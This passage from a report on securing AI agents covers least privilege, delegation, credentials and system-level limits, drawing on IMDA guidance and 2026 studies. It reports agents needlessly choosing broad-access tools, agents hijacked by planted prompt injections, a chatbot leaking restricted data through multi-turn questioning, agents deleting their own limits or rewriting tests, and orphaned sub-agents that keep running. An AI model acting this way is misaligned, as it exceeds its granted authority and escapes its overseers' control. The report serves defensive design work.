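1. *Limit access.* Users should connect only the apps they need, starting with something low-risk such as a secondary email account. They should keep agents out of banking, government and healthcare accounts.
2. *Keep control of important actions.* Users should start with read-only access where possible and approve significant actions one at a time, without choosing "always allow".
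3. *Understand how the agent uses information.* Users should check what the provider stores, who receives it and whether it trains AI models on it.
4. *Watch for scams.* Websites, emails and calendar invitations may contain hidden instructions to the agent.
5. *Consider other people.* An agent that reads a user's messages also reads what friends and colleagues wrote.

AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) adds that the agencies want users to say when an agent has written or sent a message. They also warn users not to tell agents to get around paywalls or login requirements.

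The agencies' warning about one-time passwords shows why the minimum access an agent needs can be hard to recognise. A user who connects an inbox may not realise that the agent can also read login codes a bank sends there, which could help it get into the bank account. Password-reset links create the same problem. Lee reports that the agencies suggest using a separate email account for login codes.

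### Experiments on excess access

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use access they don't need on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. For each task, the agent has six tools, any of which can complete it. Three have narrow privileges, and the other three have broader access or bypass safeguards. In one task, the user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The narrow tools make the change through the normal HR process, with its checks and logs, while one of the broad tools writes directly to the employee database.

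The narrow tools return temporary errors, such as a service being down for maintenance. The agent can try again, switch to another narrow tool or use a broad, more powerful one. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models may do better, but even a 10% rate matters if an agent performs hundreds of tasks a day.

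Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its needless use of broad tools. For one Qwen model, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but needless use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%, perhaps because a request such as updating an employee's manager is harmless. Training aimed specifically at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of needless broad-tool use to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

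Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on the same tasks. They ran eight models under five conditions:

- no help
- an instruction to follow least privilege
- a label on each tool with its type of access and a privilege score from 1 to 10
- both the instruction and the labels
- labels that gave only the tool's response time, as a control

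The privilege labels reduced early use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while the response-time labels had no such effect. But on most models, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to broad tools. The agent tried each narrow tool once and then used a broad one, although a second attempt with a narrow tool would have worked. Adding the instruction helped more. In the best case, the share of tasks a model completed without any broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

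*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark of excess privilege, identifies a different cause. Models tend to treat a request covering several items as requiring a tool with access to all of them, although they could use a narrow tool several times. For example, a model asked to correct three customers' addresses might choose a tool that can edit the whole customer database.

In all these tests, the agent chooses among tools it already has, so a deployer could prevent the problem by removing the broad tools. On ToolPrivBench, the agent could still complete its tasks if it kept trying, because the narrow tools always work eventually. In a real deployment, the narrow tools aren't guaranteed to work.

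An attacker can also make an agent misuse its access. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of 50 attempts to hijack agents' privileges. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that decide one step at a time and 79.05% against agents that make a plan first.

Fitting the coding assistant's permissions to each task could greatly reduce the risk of a malicious release. Suppose an instruction to release a tampered version of the website appears in one of the month's 50 tasks, chosen at random, and the hijack works 80% of the time. With fixed permissions, the chance of a malicious release is 80%. If the assistant has release permission only during the two tasks that need it, the chance falls to 3.2%. The benefit is much smaller if the attacker can plant the instruction in something the assistant reads during a release.

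Less is known about how many legitimate tasks would fail under tighter permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege in agents. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* notes that checking an agent's actions against a policy as it works has not been tested for effectiveness in software repositories. Documentation there often contains real commands, so a legitimate installation guide can closely resemble a prompt injection.

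### Finding the minimum

The minimum access is fairly easy to state for the refund agent. It is harder to state for a coding assistant that has to fix a failing build, because the fault could be in the code, a library or another team's repository, and nobody knows which until the work has started. IMDA gives no method for finding the minimum in such cases. It acknowledges that current authorisation systems typically use fixed scopes, while agents in complex settings may need permissions that change with the context, risk and task.

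An organisation can set an agent's permissions by giving it broad access for a trial period, logging what it uses and removing the rest. However, the agent has excess access throughout the trial, and the log is likely to miss rare needs. A permission that one task in 200 requires has about a 61% chance of not being used in the first 100 tasks. The agent may also use more access than it needs. Many of the models tested on ToolPrivBench chose broader tools than their tasks required, so their logs would have seemed to justify keeping those tools.

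Systems such as PAuth and MiniScope instead derive permissions from each request, while AgenTRIM narrows the available tools at each step. A request to summarise bug reports would give the coding assistant only read access. But requests can be ambiguous. For example, "clean up the project" could mean reformatting files or deleting them. *Authorization Architectures* also warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader access than the user intended.

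A third option is to start with very little access and let the agent ask for more. Progent, for example, narrows an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval. However, someone must stop to review a request each time the agent needs access that the deployer didn't predict, and people who approve requests out of habit will gradually restore the broad access.

*Elastic least privilege*, the proposal by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, makes extra access temporary and limits it with a budget. The agent has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others within a range its owner has set. Borrowed access expires, and while the agent holds it, it uses up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is:

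cost = closeness to a forbidden combination × sum of (power × repetition) for each borrowed permission

In the example, reading has a power of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The repetition factor starts at 1 and grows if the agent keeps asking for more. An agent's session may not combine untrusted content, sensitive data, and a way to change things or communicate outside the system. If the session involves one of these, the basic cost is multiplied by 1.5, and if it involves two, by 3. Software refuses any request that would add the third.

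For an assistant that has read public bug reports, read access to the code uses 1.5 units a minute, while read and write access together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Holding both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the assistant starts with read access, requests write access only when it has found the fault, and returns both permissions when it finishes, it holds write access for six of the 20 minutes and uses 93 units.

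Parkinson and colleagues also simulate an attack in which the assistant receives a planted instruction to collect and publish private code. The assistant gains read access to eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the software blocks its attempts to publish because of the ban on combining private access with publishing.

These examples use illustrative numbers, and nobody yet knows whether agents would respond sensibly to the costs. The guarantees also hold only if every tool is labelled correctly and nothing can bypass the system that issues permissions. An attacker could stop legitimate work by using up the budget. Some ordinary jobs, such as moving private code into a public project, would need an exception from the owner.

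The ban on dangerous combinations could be useful without the budget, because a deployer can apply it without knowing the exact minimum. The coding assistant can summarise public bug reports without access to private code, so the ban doesn't interfere with that task. A personal assistant like OpenClaw is a harder case because it reads emails from strangers, has access to private messages and sends replies, and its user wants all three. The user would have to give up one of them or approve what the assistant sends.

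## Whose authority an agent acts under

Least privilege limits how much access an agent has. To enforce it, a system must identify whose permissions the agent is using. For example, a rule that only the finance team may open the payroll file can't be enforced unless the system can identify who is making the request. When a finance manager asks an agent to read the file, the system could treat the request as the manager's, the agent's or the company's, and it might allow the request in one case and refuse it in another.

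*Authentication* establishes who or what is making a request. *Authorisation* determines whether that person or program may take the requested action. *Delegation* lets one party use some of another's authority to act on their behalf. The owner of the homeware shop could delegate authority by sending an employee to the bank with a signed letter. The bank would authenticate the employee by checking an identity card, then authorise the withdrawal only if the letter covers it. For agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent may carry it out for a particular person or task.

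### Rules on identity

IMDA wants organisations to manage agents' identities much as they already manage those of their staff. It gives four rules:

- *Unique*: each agent has its own identity and can prove it cryptographically, for example with a secret key that no other program holds.
- *Accounted for*: the identity is linked to a supervising agent, a human user or a department.
- *Differentiated by capacity*: records show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person.
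- *Centrally managed*: one system issues and tracks all agents' identities and permissions, so the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

Suppose an employee at the homeware shop lets a stock agent use their login, and the agent deletes 300 product listings. The log will show that the employee deleted them. If the agent has its own identity, the log can show that the agent deleted them on the employee's behalf, and the shop can suspend the agent without locking the employee out.

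A supervising agent can't take responsibility, so a link to one is useful only if it leads to a person or department. The central list also covers only the agents that people register. *Authorization Architectures* calls unregistered agents "shadow agents" and warns that burdensome rules encourage people to create them. It recommends making registration easier than avoiding it.

### Rules on authority

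IMDA says an agent's authority should generally be narrow, limited to a period or session, and non-transferable, with a defined way to request more. Users shouldn't be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have, and the organisation should record what they delegate.

This ceiling is a rule of thumb for permissions that a user sets. An agent can also get permissions from its role. A customer can't take money from the homeware shop's account, but the refund agent can send the customer money from it because the agent acts for the shop, within limits the shop has set. Similarly, Dayos's IT agent can reset passwords for employees who have no administrator rights. The ceiling is therefore the permissions of whoever authorised the agent, who may not be the person giving it instructions.

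### The confused deputy

A program with its own access can be led to use that access for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its home directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

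The customer wasn't allowed to change the billing file, but the compiler was. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", since it drew authority from both the customer and Tymshare and could not keep the two apart. Blocking that one file name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command for choosing between the two sources of authority, but some of its programs needed more than two.

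Hardy's preferred solution was a *capability*, which here means a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for doing so.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same problem for agents. If R is the set of permitted pairings between users or programs and resources, an agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which:

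(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee with no access to the HR database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for its administrative work and shows the salaries.

A stranger can also exploit an agent's access by writing something the agent will read. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was read-only. The second agent sends a payment request with a valid credential. The payment service can confirm which agent sent the request, but not that the instruction came from an email.

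IMDA's ceiling would stop the salary request but might not stop the payment. If the user is allowed to pay invoices, the agent has stayed within the user's permissions. The formal definition above doesn't cover this case either. The broader definition in *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) does, because it covers cases where someone manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose.

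Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited three common software toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent may use a tool with particular values, such as a certain amount or bank account. In a demonstration with simulated payments, LangChain's standard settings let a call replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. A check against a list of verified accounts, kept out of the model's reach, blocked the same call.

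The risk also depends on the model. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which planted instructions presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in an average of 60% of cases, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. A company that chooses a cheap model to handle many requests may therefore rely more on the checks around the model.

### Hard cases for the ceiling

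The ceiling is hard to apply when an agent serves two colleagues with different rights, as it would if the homeware shop added an assistant to a chat channel that a finance manager and a warehouse worker share.

| Data | Finance manager | Warehouse worker | Safe to post in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salaries | Yes | No | No |
| Stock locations | No | Yes | No |

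If the assistant uses the rights of whoever asks, the manager can request a salary in the channel and the worker can read the answer. This leaks the salary even though the assistant stays within the manager's permissions. The safe rule is to post only what everyone in the channel may see, although in a large channel that could be very little. The shop could instead have the assistant reply privately under each person's own rights. It would have to keep the assistant's memories of the two people separate, or the assistant might reveal a salary from the manager's conversation to the worker. IMDA acknowledges that current authentication systems typically assume a single individual and work poorly for agents that serve several people.

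Using sub-agents seems to conflict with the rule that authority is non-transferable, because an agent that passes its credential to a sub-agent also transfers its authority. IMDA doesn't explain how to reconcile the two, but a sensible reading is that the sub-agent should get a new, narrower credential.

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that works this way. Each time an agent hands over part of a task, the broker issues a short-lived token that only the receiving agent can use, and only for that part. They compared this with passing one broad credential down the chain, in 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with the broad credential, but an average of 1.5 with its own token. The size of the difference depends on the simulated environment, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents. Still,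 when the company adds more systems, a sub-agent might gain access to them with a broad credential but not with a narrow token.

Narrowing an agent's authority can't prevent every leak. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a monitor doesn't check what an agent sends or how much, it can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. A sub-agent allowed to email a supplier about a late delivery could also include the shop's profit margins. To prevent this, the shop would have to check the email's contents as well as its destination.

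A sub-agent can also continue to act after its authority has ended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", which keep running after someone stops their supervising agent. It therefore recommends that withdrawing a permission should interrupt agents in the middle of a task, since a check at the start isn't enough.

When an agent runs with no user present, it may be unclear whose permissions should limit it. Suppose a shop employee sets up an agent to reorder stock every night and later moves to the marketing team. If the agent keeps the employee's old rights, it can do more than the employee is now allowed to do. If it gets the employee's new rights, it may be unable to order anything. It would be better for the shop to give the agent its own role-based permissions and make the purchasing team accountable for it. This fits IMDA's distinction between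 an agent acting independently and one acting for someone.

Expiry dates on credentials help only partly with long-running work. *Authorization Architectures* notes that a credential can remain valid after the task ends, or expire halfway through. It suggests limiting the number of uses and renewing checks during the task, though too many checks add to approval fatigue. An agent that needs more authority at night can send a request to someone's phone and wait, which is slow but avoids granting the authority in advance.

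A **manager with far more access than the task needs** shows that the rule can permit too much. Suppose a finance director who may approve payments of up to $500,000 asks an agent to pay a $300 catering bill. Under the ceiling alone, the agent could send $500,000 to anyone. The deployer also has to apply least privilege:

agent's permissions = what the user may do ∩ what the task needs ∩ what the deployer allows the agent to do

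The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only the permissions that appear in all three sets. For the catering bill, that is one payment of $300 to the caterer. The ceiling is the easiest of the three to enforce because the organisation already has a record of the director's rights. Someone still has to work out what the task needs, and if they get it wrong, a senior person's ceiling gives little protection.

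### Scoped tokens

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. An agent that needs to read a user's calendar could get access as follows:

1. The agent sends the user to the calendar service's login page, along with a list of the access it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves the list.
3. The service issues a token, a string of characters that gives the agent the approved kinds of access, called *scopes*, for a limited time.
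4. The agent includes the token in each request, and the service checks it before responding.
5. The token expires, or someone revokes it.

Scopes are often too coarse for agents. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a scope for reading files, which doesn't specify the purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive the contents or how often the agent may use the scope. One extension to OAuth can add details of a particular transaction, such as the payee and amount. Another, called token exchange, can record that an agent is acting on a user's behalf, so the service's log can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

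Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it. If a planted instruction makes an agent reveal its token, a stranger can use the agent's access until the token expires or someone revokes it. Some newer tokens work only if the sender proves it is the program that originally received them.

### Credentials the agent never sees

For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends *credential injection*, which keeps passwords and tokens away from the agent altogether:

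1. The agent prepares a request with a placeholder where the credential should go.
2. The request goes to a proxy, an intermediary service that controls which outside services the agent may contact.
3. The proxy retrieves the real credential from a secure store and puts it in the request.
4. The proxy forwards the request, so the outside service receives the credential but the agent never does.

IMDA also wants these credentials to be narrow and short-lived, and to belong to the agent rather than be copied from its user. Credential injection prevents theft of a credential more reliably than misuse of the access it gives. A prompt injection can't make the agent reveal a credential it has never had, but it can still make the agent send the proxy a harmful request, and the proxy will add the credential if the rules allow the request.

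### Terminal 3's payroll credential

Before each monthly payroll run, Terminal 3's human resources director issues a credential that covers employee records and limits the total transfer to base salaries plus a margin. According to IMDA, the credential also sets the government-mandated contribution rates and the limits on expense claims, including eligible categories and daily caps.

Salaries, identity numbers and bank details stay in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of computer hardware. The agent works with reference codes that stand for employees, and receives only general reasons when something needs attention. Every action goes through the protected area, which checks it against the credential, blocks anything out of scope and records the attempt in a log that nobody can alter.

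This arrangement handles several of the hard cases. The director doesn't have to be present during the run, the authority lasts for one cycle, and the agent gets much less access than the director presumably has. It also separates the two masters in Hardy's story fairly well, because text in an expense claim can't change the director's limits.

The ceiling leaves room for error. If base salaries total $200,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can transfer up to $210,000. It could overpay one employee by $10,000 within that limit, unless a separate check on that employee's pay caught the mistake. The system also can't detect a wrong contribution rate entered by the director. IMDA reports no test results for the system. The method suits payroll because someone can state the records, rates and amounts in advance.

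### The City Developments test

City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company, has an internal chatbot that answers managers' questions about the business. A supervising agent checks the user's role and passes the question to an agent for the relevant domain. CDL wanted to know whether users could get information they had no right to see, so the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the system.

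In the test IMDA describes, Knovel used seven accounts with different rights across the property, finance, commercial and hospitality domains. The testers logged into restricted accounts and gradually introduced indirect questions about forbidden domains. For example, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its internal instructions to see whether it would correct the errors and reveal the rest of the instructions.

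Knovel found that the system generally blocked direct requests and refused an indirect request made at the start of a new conversation. But it complied with the same indirect request when the testers asked several legitimate questions first. In some cases it confirmed or corrected the testers' guesses about restricted information. CDL fixed the problem, and Knovel confirmed in a second round that the bypass no longer worked. However, the system had begun refusing to explain how it reached its answers, although it had explained this properly before.

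Knovel hasn't published a failure rate, so the result shows that the leak was possible but not how common it was. The users' rights didn't change during the conversations, so the earlier questions should have made no difference to what they could see. This suggests that access depended partly on how a model interpreted the conversation. Testing took Knovel about 240 hours, including the second round, and CDL's technical team spent about 50 hours on preparation. A smaller company might struggle to spare that much time, but it could at least log into a restricted account and try a few long conversations.

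### What identity standards lack

Existing standards work fairly well for one agent that uses several tools inside a single organisation, but less well when agents act for several people, create sub-agents or deal with other companies' systems. For a fuller account of these problems, IMDA refers deployers to a white paper that the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, announced in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). In a submission to NIST, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) still saw a mismatch between what people expect of agent identity and what developers have implemented.

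Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine standards and related technologies with eight requirements for safe delegation, and none met all eight. Some can narrow authority at each handover, others can tie a credential to one program, and others can replace keys automatically. But no standard combines narrower authority, a short-lived credential tied to the sub-agent, and a check outside the model each time one agent delegates to another.

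MCP's authorisation rules have some of these features. IMDA points deployers to the November 2025 version. Dantuluri and Sundi examined the 28 July 2026 revision, which supports short-lived tokens and ties each token to a particular server. That revision still has no way to narrow authority at each handover between agents, or to record the whole chain of handovers back to the person who started it.

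There is also no widely accepted way to express a task's purpose so that software can enforce it. *Authorization Architectures* also notes that an agent may combine sources its user is allowed to see and learn something the user has no right to know. Checking each source separately won't catch this. For instance, an assistant with access to a colleague's calendar and location might work out that the colleague is receiving medical treatment.

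Jasmin Lau told Singapore's Parliament on 4 November 2026 that confidence in agents depends on knowing who an agent is, what it may do and who is accountable for it, AsiaOne reports. IMDA is exploring with GoDaddy, Infoblox, Cloudflare and Google whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could also identify agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with financial institutions and AI companies on a system that would verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction and record what the agent did.

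The first project might let a shop confirm that an agent belongs to a particular company, but not that a customer has authorised it to spend $500. The registry Tin Pei Ling proposed would also let others check an agent's mandate. The financial system would check authority for each transaction, so it could stop a payment outside the agent's mandate. But if a customer has authorised an agent to buy office supplies and text on a website leads it to order 40 printers, the order might still pass every check.

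## Limits enforced by the system and limits written in the prompt

The homeware shop can cap refunds at $100 by adding a sentence to its agent's instructions. This is a *prompt-level limit*, which works only if the model follows it. The shop can also program its order system to reject larger refunds. This is a *system-level limit*, which software outside the model enforces, so a $400 refund fails even if a customer convinces the model that it is justified.

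IMDA prefers system-level limits, especially for higher-risk actions, but its sample controls also include prompt-level ones, such as prompting an agent to check its plan against the user's instructions. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA wants deployers to add monitoring or human review to catch failures. It also points out that system-level limits can be the same for every user, while prompt-level limits tend to vary.

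The preference applies to both tools and procedures. A deployer can block an agent from calling a tool, or allow only certain uses, such as reading, instead of telling the agent not to use it. A deployer can also build a set procedure into the workflow instead of telling the agent to follow it. For example, the shop could have ordinary software retrieve the order, ask the model only whether the photo shows a damaged lamp, and then calculate the refund. The model couldn't skip retrieving the order because the software would control that step.

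Procedures need different treatment from forbidden actions, because an agent can break a policy by skipping a step. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) notes that a check on a single risky action doesn't guide a customer-service agent through the steps that should come before it, such as identifying the customer. The paper's system turns a company's policy into a map of steps, checks the agent's progress after each customer message and tells the agent what is missing. The agent can still ignore this advice, so the system is less strict than a fixed workflow, but it copes better when a customer changes the subject.

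### The argument for system-level limits

1. A model follows an instruction most of the time, but not always.
2. The text an agent reads can make it less likely to comply, and outsiders write some of that text.
3. A fixed check outside the model gives the same answer to the same request, whatever the model has read.
4. If every route to an action passes through such a check, and the agent can't alter it, a forbidden action fails however the model behaves.
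5. Deployers should therefore enforce their most important limits outside the model.

In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for the first premise. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 with requests designed to make it break a policy, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. When the model didn't know the policy, it carried out a forbidden action in over 98% of these cases. With the policy in its prompt, it still did so in 13–15% of them, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. The instruction helped, but a company couldn't rely on it to protect large payments.

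Much lower failure rates also add up. If an instruction works 99.9% of the time and the refund agent handles 100 requests a day, there is about a 10% chance of a breach on any given day and a 95% chance of at least one in a month. (This assumes that failures are independent.)

In the tests by Shang and colleagues, every violation involved a tool the agent was allowed to use. Removing forbidden tools would have prevented none of them, so a system-level limit often has to check the amount, account or record as well as the tool.

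The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a coding assistant must run the tests before it *commits* a change (saves it to the project's history). Software that checks tool calls can block a commit command. But the assistant could put the command in a script and run it, and the software would detect only a request to run a script.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *ActPlane* with 190 samples of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. Their system enforces rules in the operating system, which handles every command no matter how the agent started it. It led to the right outcome in 75.8% of samples, compared with 45–49% for three systems that check individual tool calls. Those three systems did about as well on direct violations but caught almost none of those hidden behind a harmless-looking command. ActPlane still missed 23% of the violations, often because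 a rule was too narrow.

### Wrong rules and unwritten ones

Software enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. If someone at the shop types $1,000 instead of $100 as the refund limit, the order system will approve a $900 refund every time. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that its monitor blocks whatever the policy forbids, but only if the monitor covers every relevant action and receives accurate information about it. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy is what the company wanted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an open problem.

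A rule can also be too coarse. The $100 cap stops a fraudulent $400 refund, but it also delays a legitimate refund for a $120 lamp that arrived broken. The shop can send such cases to a person, which is tolerable if there are few of them.

Some rules aren't suited to enforcement by software. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. About 17% concerned only reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain the reasoning behind a change. Software could in principle check the other 83%, but only about a quarter of those contained all the necessary details. For instance, "Run the full test suite" doesn't specify the command, and a ban on updating software libraries "without approval" depends on what the user has approved.

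A model can fill in the missing details. GPT-5.5 read the projects and converted 607 of the rules into a form that ActPlane could enforce, at about three cents each. Rules written by a model can still be wrong. In the tests of coding work, ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 permitted samples, 17 of them because a model had written a rule too broadly. However, a person can review a written rule before deployment, which isn't possible with a model's interpretation of an instruction during a task.

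IMDA accepts *model-based safeguards*, in which a model makes the judgment, for risks that fixed rules can't define well. Its example is harmful content, which can take many forms. The shop could block a list of insults in its agent's replies, but the list wouldn't catch a polite message telling a customer to repair a live electrical fitting.

Shang and colleagues trained a separate model to check an agent's proposed actions against a written policy. The model let through forbidden actions in about 8% of the cases designed to cause them, a lower rate than when the policy was put in the agent's own prompt. But it also blocked something in 6–7% of legitimate cases. Software enforces the block whatever the agent tries to do, but a model still decides what to block, and it can be wrong. They note that a deployer who has a complete, exact check can still use it directly.

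Companies can combine both kinds of limit. Cyber Sierra has a second model criticise its questionnaire agent's answers, and also scores them automatically for relevance and for how well the evidence supports them. If an answer hasn't passed both checks within three rounds, software ends the attempt. Google also advocates combining fixed controls with defences that rely on a model's reasoning. For the refund agent, a model could judge whether a complaint seems genuine while the order system enforces the cap, so a wrong judgment costs at most $100.

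### Where to enforce a limit

| Place | What a deployer can do there | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Reject a refund above $100 or a badly formatted account number | Actions that use a different tool |
| MCP layer | Allow only trusted servers, remove addresses from results, log requests | Tools connected some other way |
| Gateway or proxy | Choose which outside services the agent can contact, inspect or change its requests, limit their frequency | Actions on the agent's own computer |
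| Network | Block all connections except those to listed destinations | Harmful requests to a listed destination |
| Sandbox or operating system | Restrict files, programs, memory and running time | Mistakes made within those restrictions |

MSD's planned policy gateway and Terminal 3's hardware checks fit this pattern too, since both put the decision outside the model.

The actions a limit can block depend on where it is enforced. The order system can distinguish a $20 refund from a $2,000 one, but it has no control over code that contacts an unknown website. A firewall can stop that connection but can't distinguish between the two refunds, because both go to the same payment provider. The shop therefore needs limits in more than one place.

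For OpenClaw, IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) recommends a proxy over a simple firewall list of permitted services. If the list includes an email service, the agent can use it to send one message or ten thousand. A proxy can limit the number of messages and inspect their contents, and it gives the deployer one record of everything the agent sent out.

Sandboxes suit code that an agent has written, because nobody can know beforehand what it will do. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an example in which such code runs with no network access and with limits on memory, processor use and running time. If a planted instruction makes the agent write code that collects passwords, the code has no network connection to send them over. The sandbox wouldn't detect an ordinary arithmetic error in the code.

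### Controls that operate while the agent runs

A deployer can set some limits before launch, for example by removing the refund agent's web browser, but others depend on what the agent has already done. IMDA uses the term *runtime controls* for controls that monitor and intervene during a task, and gives rate limits and input validation as examples. The shop's $5,000 daily cap is also a runtime control, because the order system must add up the day's refunds before it approves or rejects the next one.

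Enforcing rules about sequence requires a similar record. For "test before committing", software has to track whether the tests passed and whether anyone has edited the code since. About 16% of the rules Zheng and colleagues found in the projects depended on earlier events, and 81% of the projects had at least one such rule.

Zheng and colleagues compared two versions of ActPlane, one that explained which rule the agent had broken and how to comply, and one that returned only a generic error. Both detected about the same share of violations, but the agent went on to comply in 98% of detected cases with the explanation and 31% with the generic error. An agent that doesn't know why an action failed may look for another way to do it, so deployers should probably treat the wording of error messages as part of the control.

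### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

Without any malicious intent, a coding assistant might open the configuration file and delete a network rule that blocks a download it needs to finish its task. An attacker could also plant an instruction telling the assistant to remove the limit first and then take the forbidden action.

If an agent can edit a rule that limits it, the limit holds only as long as the agent doesn't change it, so the rule is no stronger than an instruction in the prompt. IMDA therefore recommends running the off-switch, the rules on outgoing connections and the logging on separate infrastructure that the agent can neither access nor modify. It also recommends enforcing human approval outside the prompt where possible, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask for approval.

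The information a rule relies on also needs protection. A rule that allows a release only after the tests pass achieves little if the assistant can rewrite the tests. The same goes for the shop's daily cap if the order system adds up refunds from a file the agent can edit.

An agent can safely be allowed to tighten its own limits. In ActPlane, a privileged program loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself and its sub-agents, but it can't delete or weaken the original rules, or create conditions that would trigger an exception to them. This is useful when a sub-agent needs access to only one folder and nobody could have known in advance which one.

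IMDA warns that a deployer can define a network restriction that never takes effect because of an underlying system setting. This is another reason to test before launch whether forbidden actions are blocked.

### Security and completed tasks

System-level limits can stop an agent from completing its tasks. Many researchers measure this effect with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. It records how many of these attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

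*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker, which uses another model to rewrite the planted text over six rounds and learns only whether each version worked. The table shows some of the defences with GPT-4o-mini, which is easy to mislead, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't. The "tasks" columns give the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

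| Defence | Type | GPT-4o-mini: attacks | GPT-4o-mini: tasks | Haiku 4.5: attacks | Haiku 4.5: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.4% | 66.7% | 1.8% | 70.2% |
| Reminder of the user's request | Prompt | 40.4% | 68.4% | 1.0% | 68.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter on incoming text | 28.0% | 43.9% | 0.8% | 47.4% |
| Progent | System | 7.7% | 63.2% | 0.5% | 63.2% |
| CaMeL | System | 0.0% | 26.3% | 0.5% | 40.4% |

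Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. CaMeL (2025) plans before the agent reads any outside content, then tracks where each piece of data came from so that untrusted text can't determine a consequential action.

With GPT-4o-mini, the system-level defences were far more secure than the reminder, and Progent reduced task completion by only a few percentage points. With Haiku 4.5, there were far fewer successful attacks left to prevent. CaMeL stopped about one more attack per hundred attempts, but the agent completed 30 fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. That tradeoff makes sense for an agent that moves large sums, but probably not for one that books meeting rooms.

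A deployer still has reason to set other limits on a resistant model. The attacker had only six rounds, and a more persistent one might do better. The vendor may also replace the model with one that is less resistant.

PIGuard's results show why tests with fixed attacks can mislead. It blocked all of the benchmark's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker adapted. The filter detects text that resembles an instruction, and the successful attacks resembled ordinary business information. Progent and CaMeL don't have to recognise an attack, because they restrict what the agent can do after reading it.

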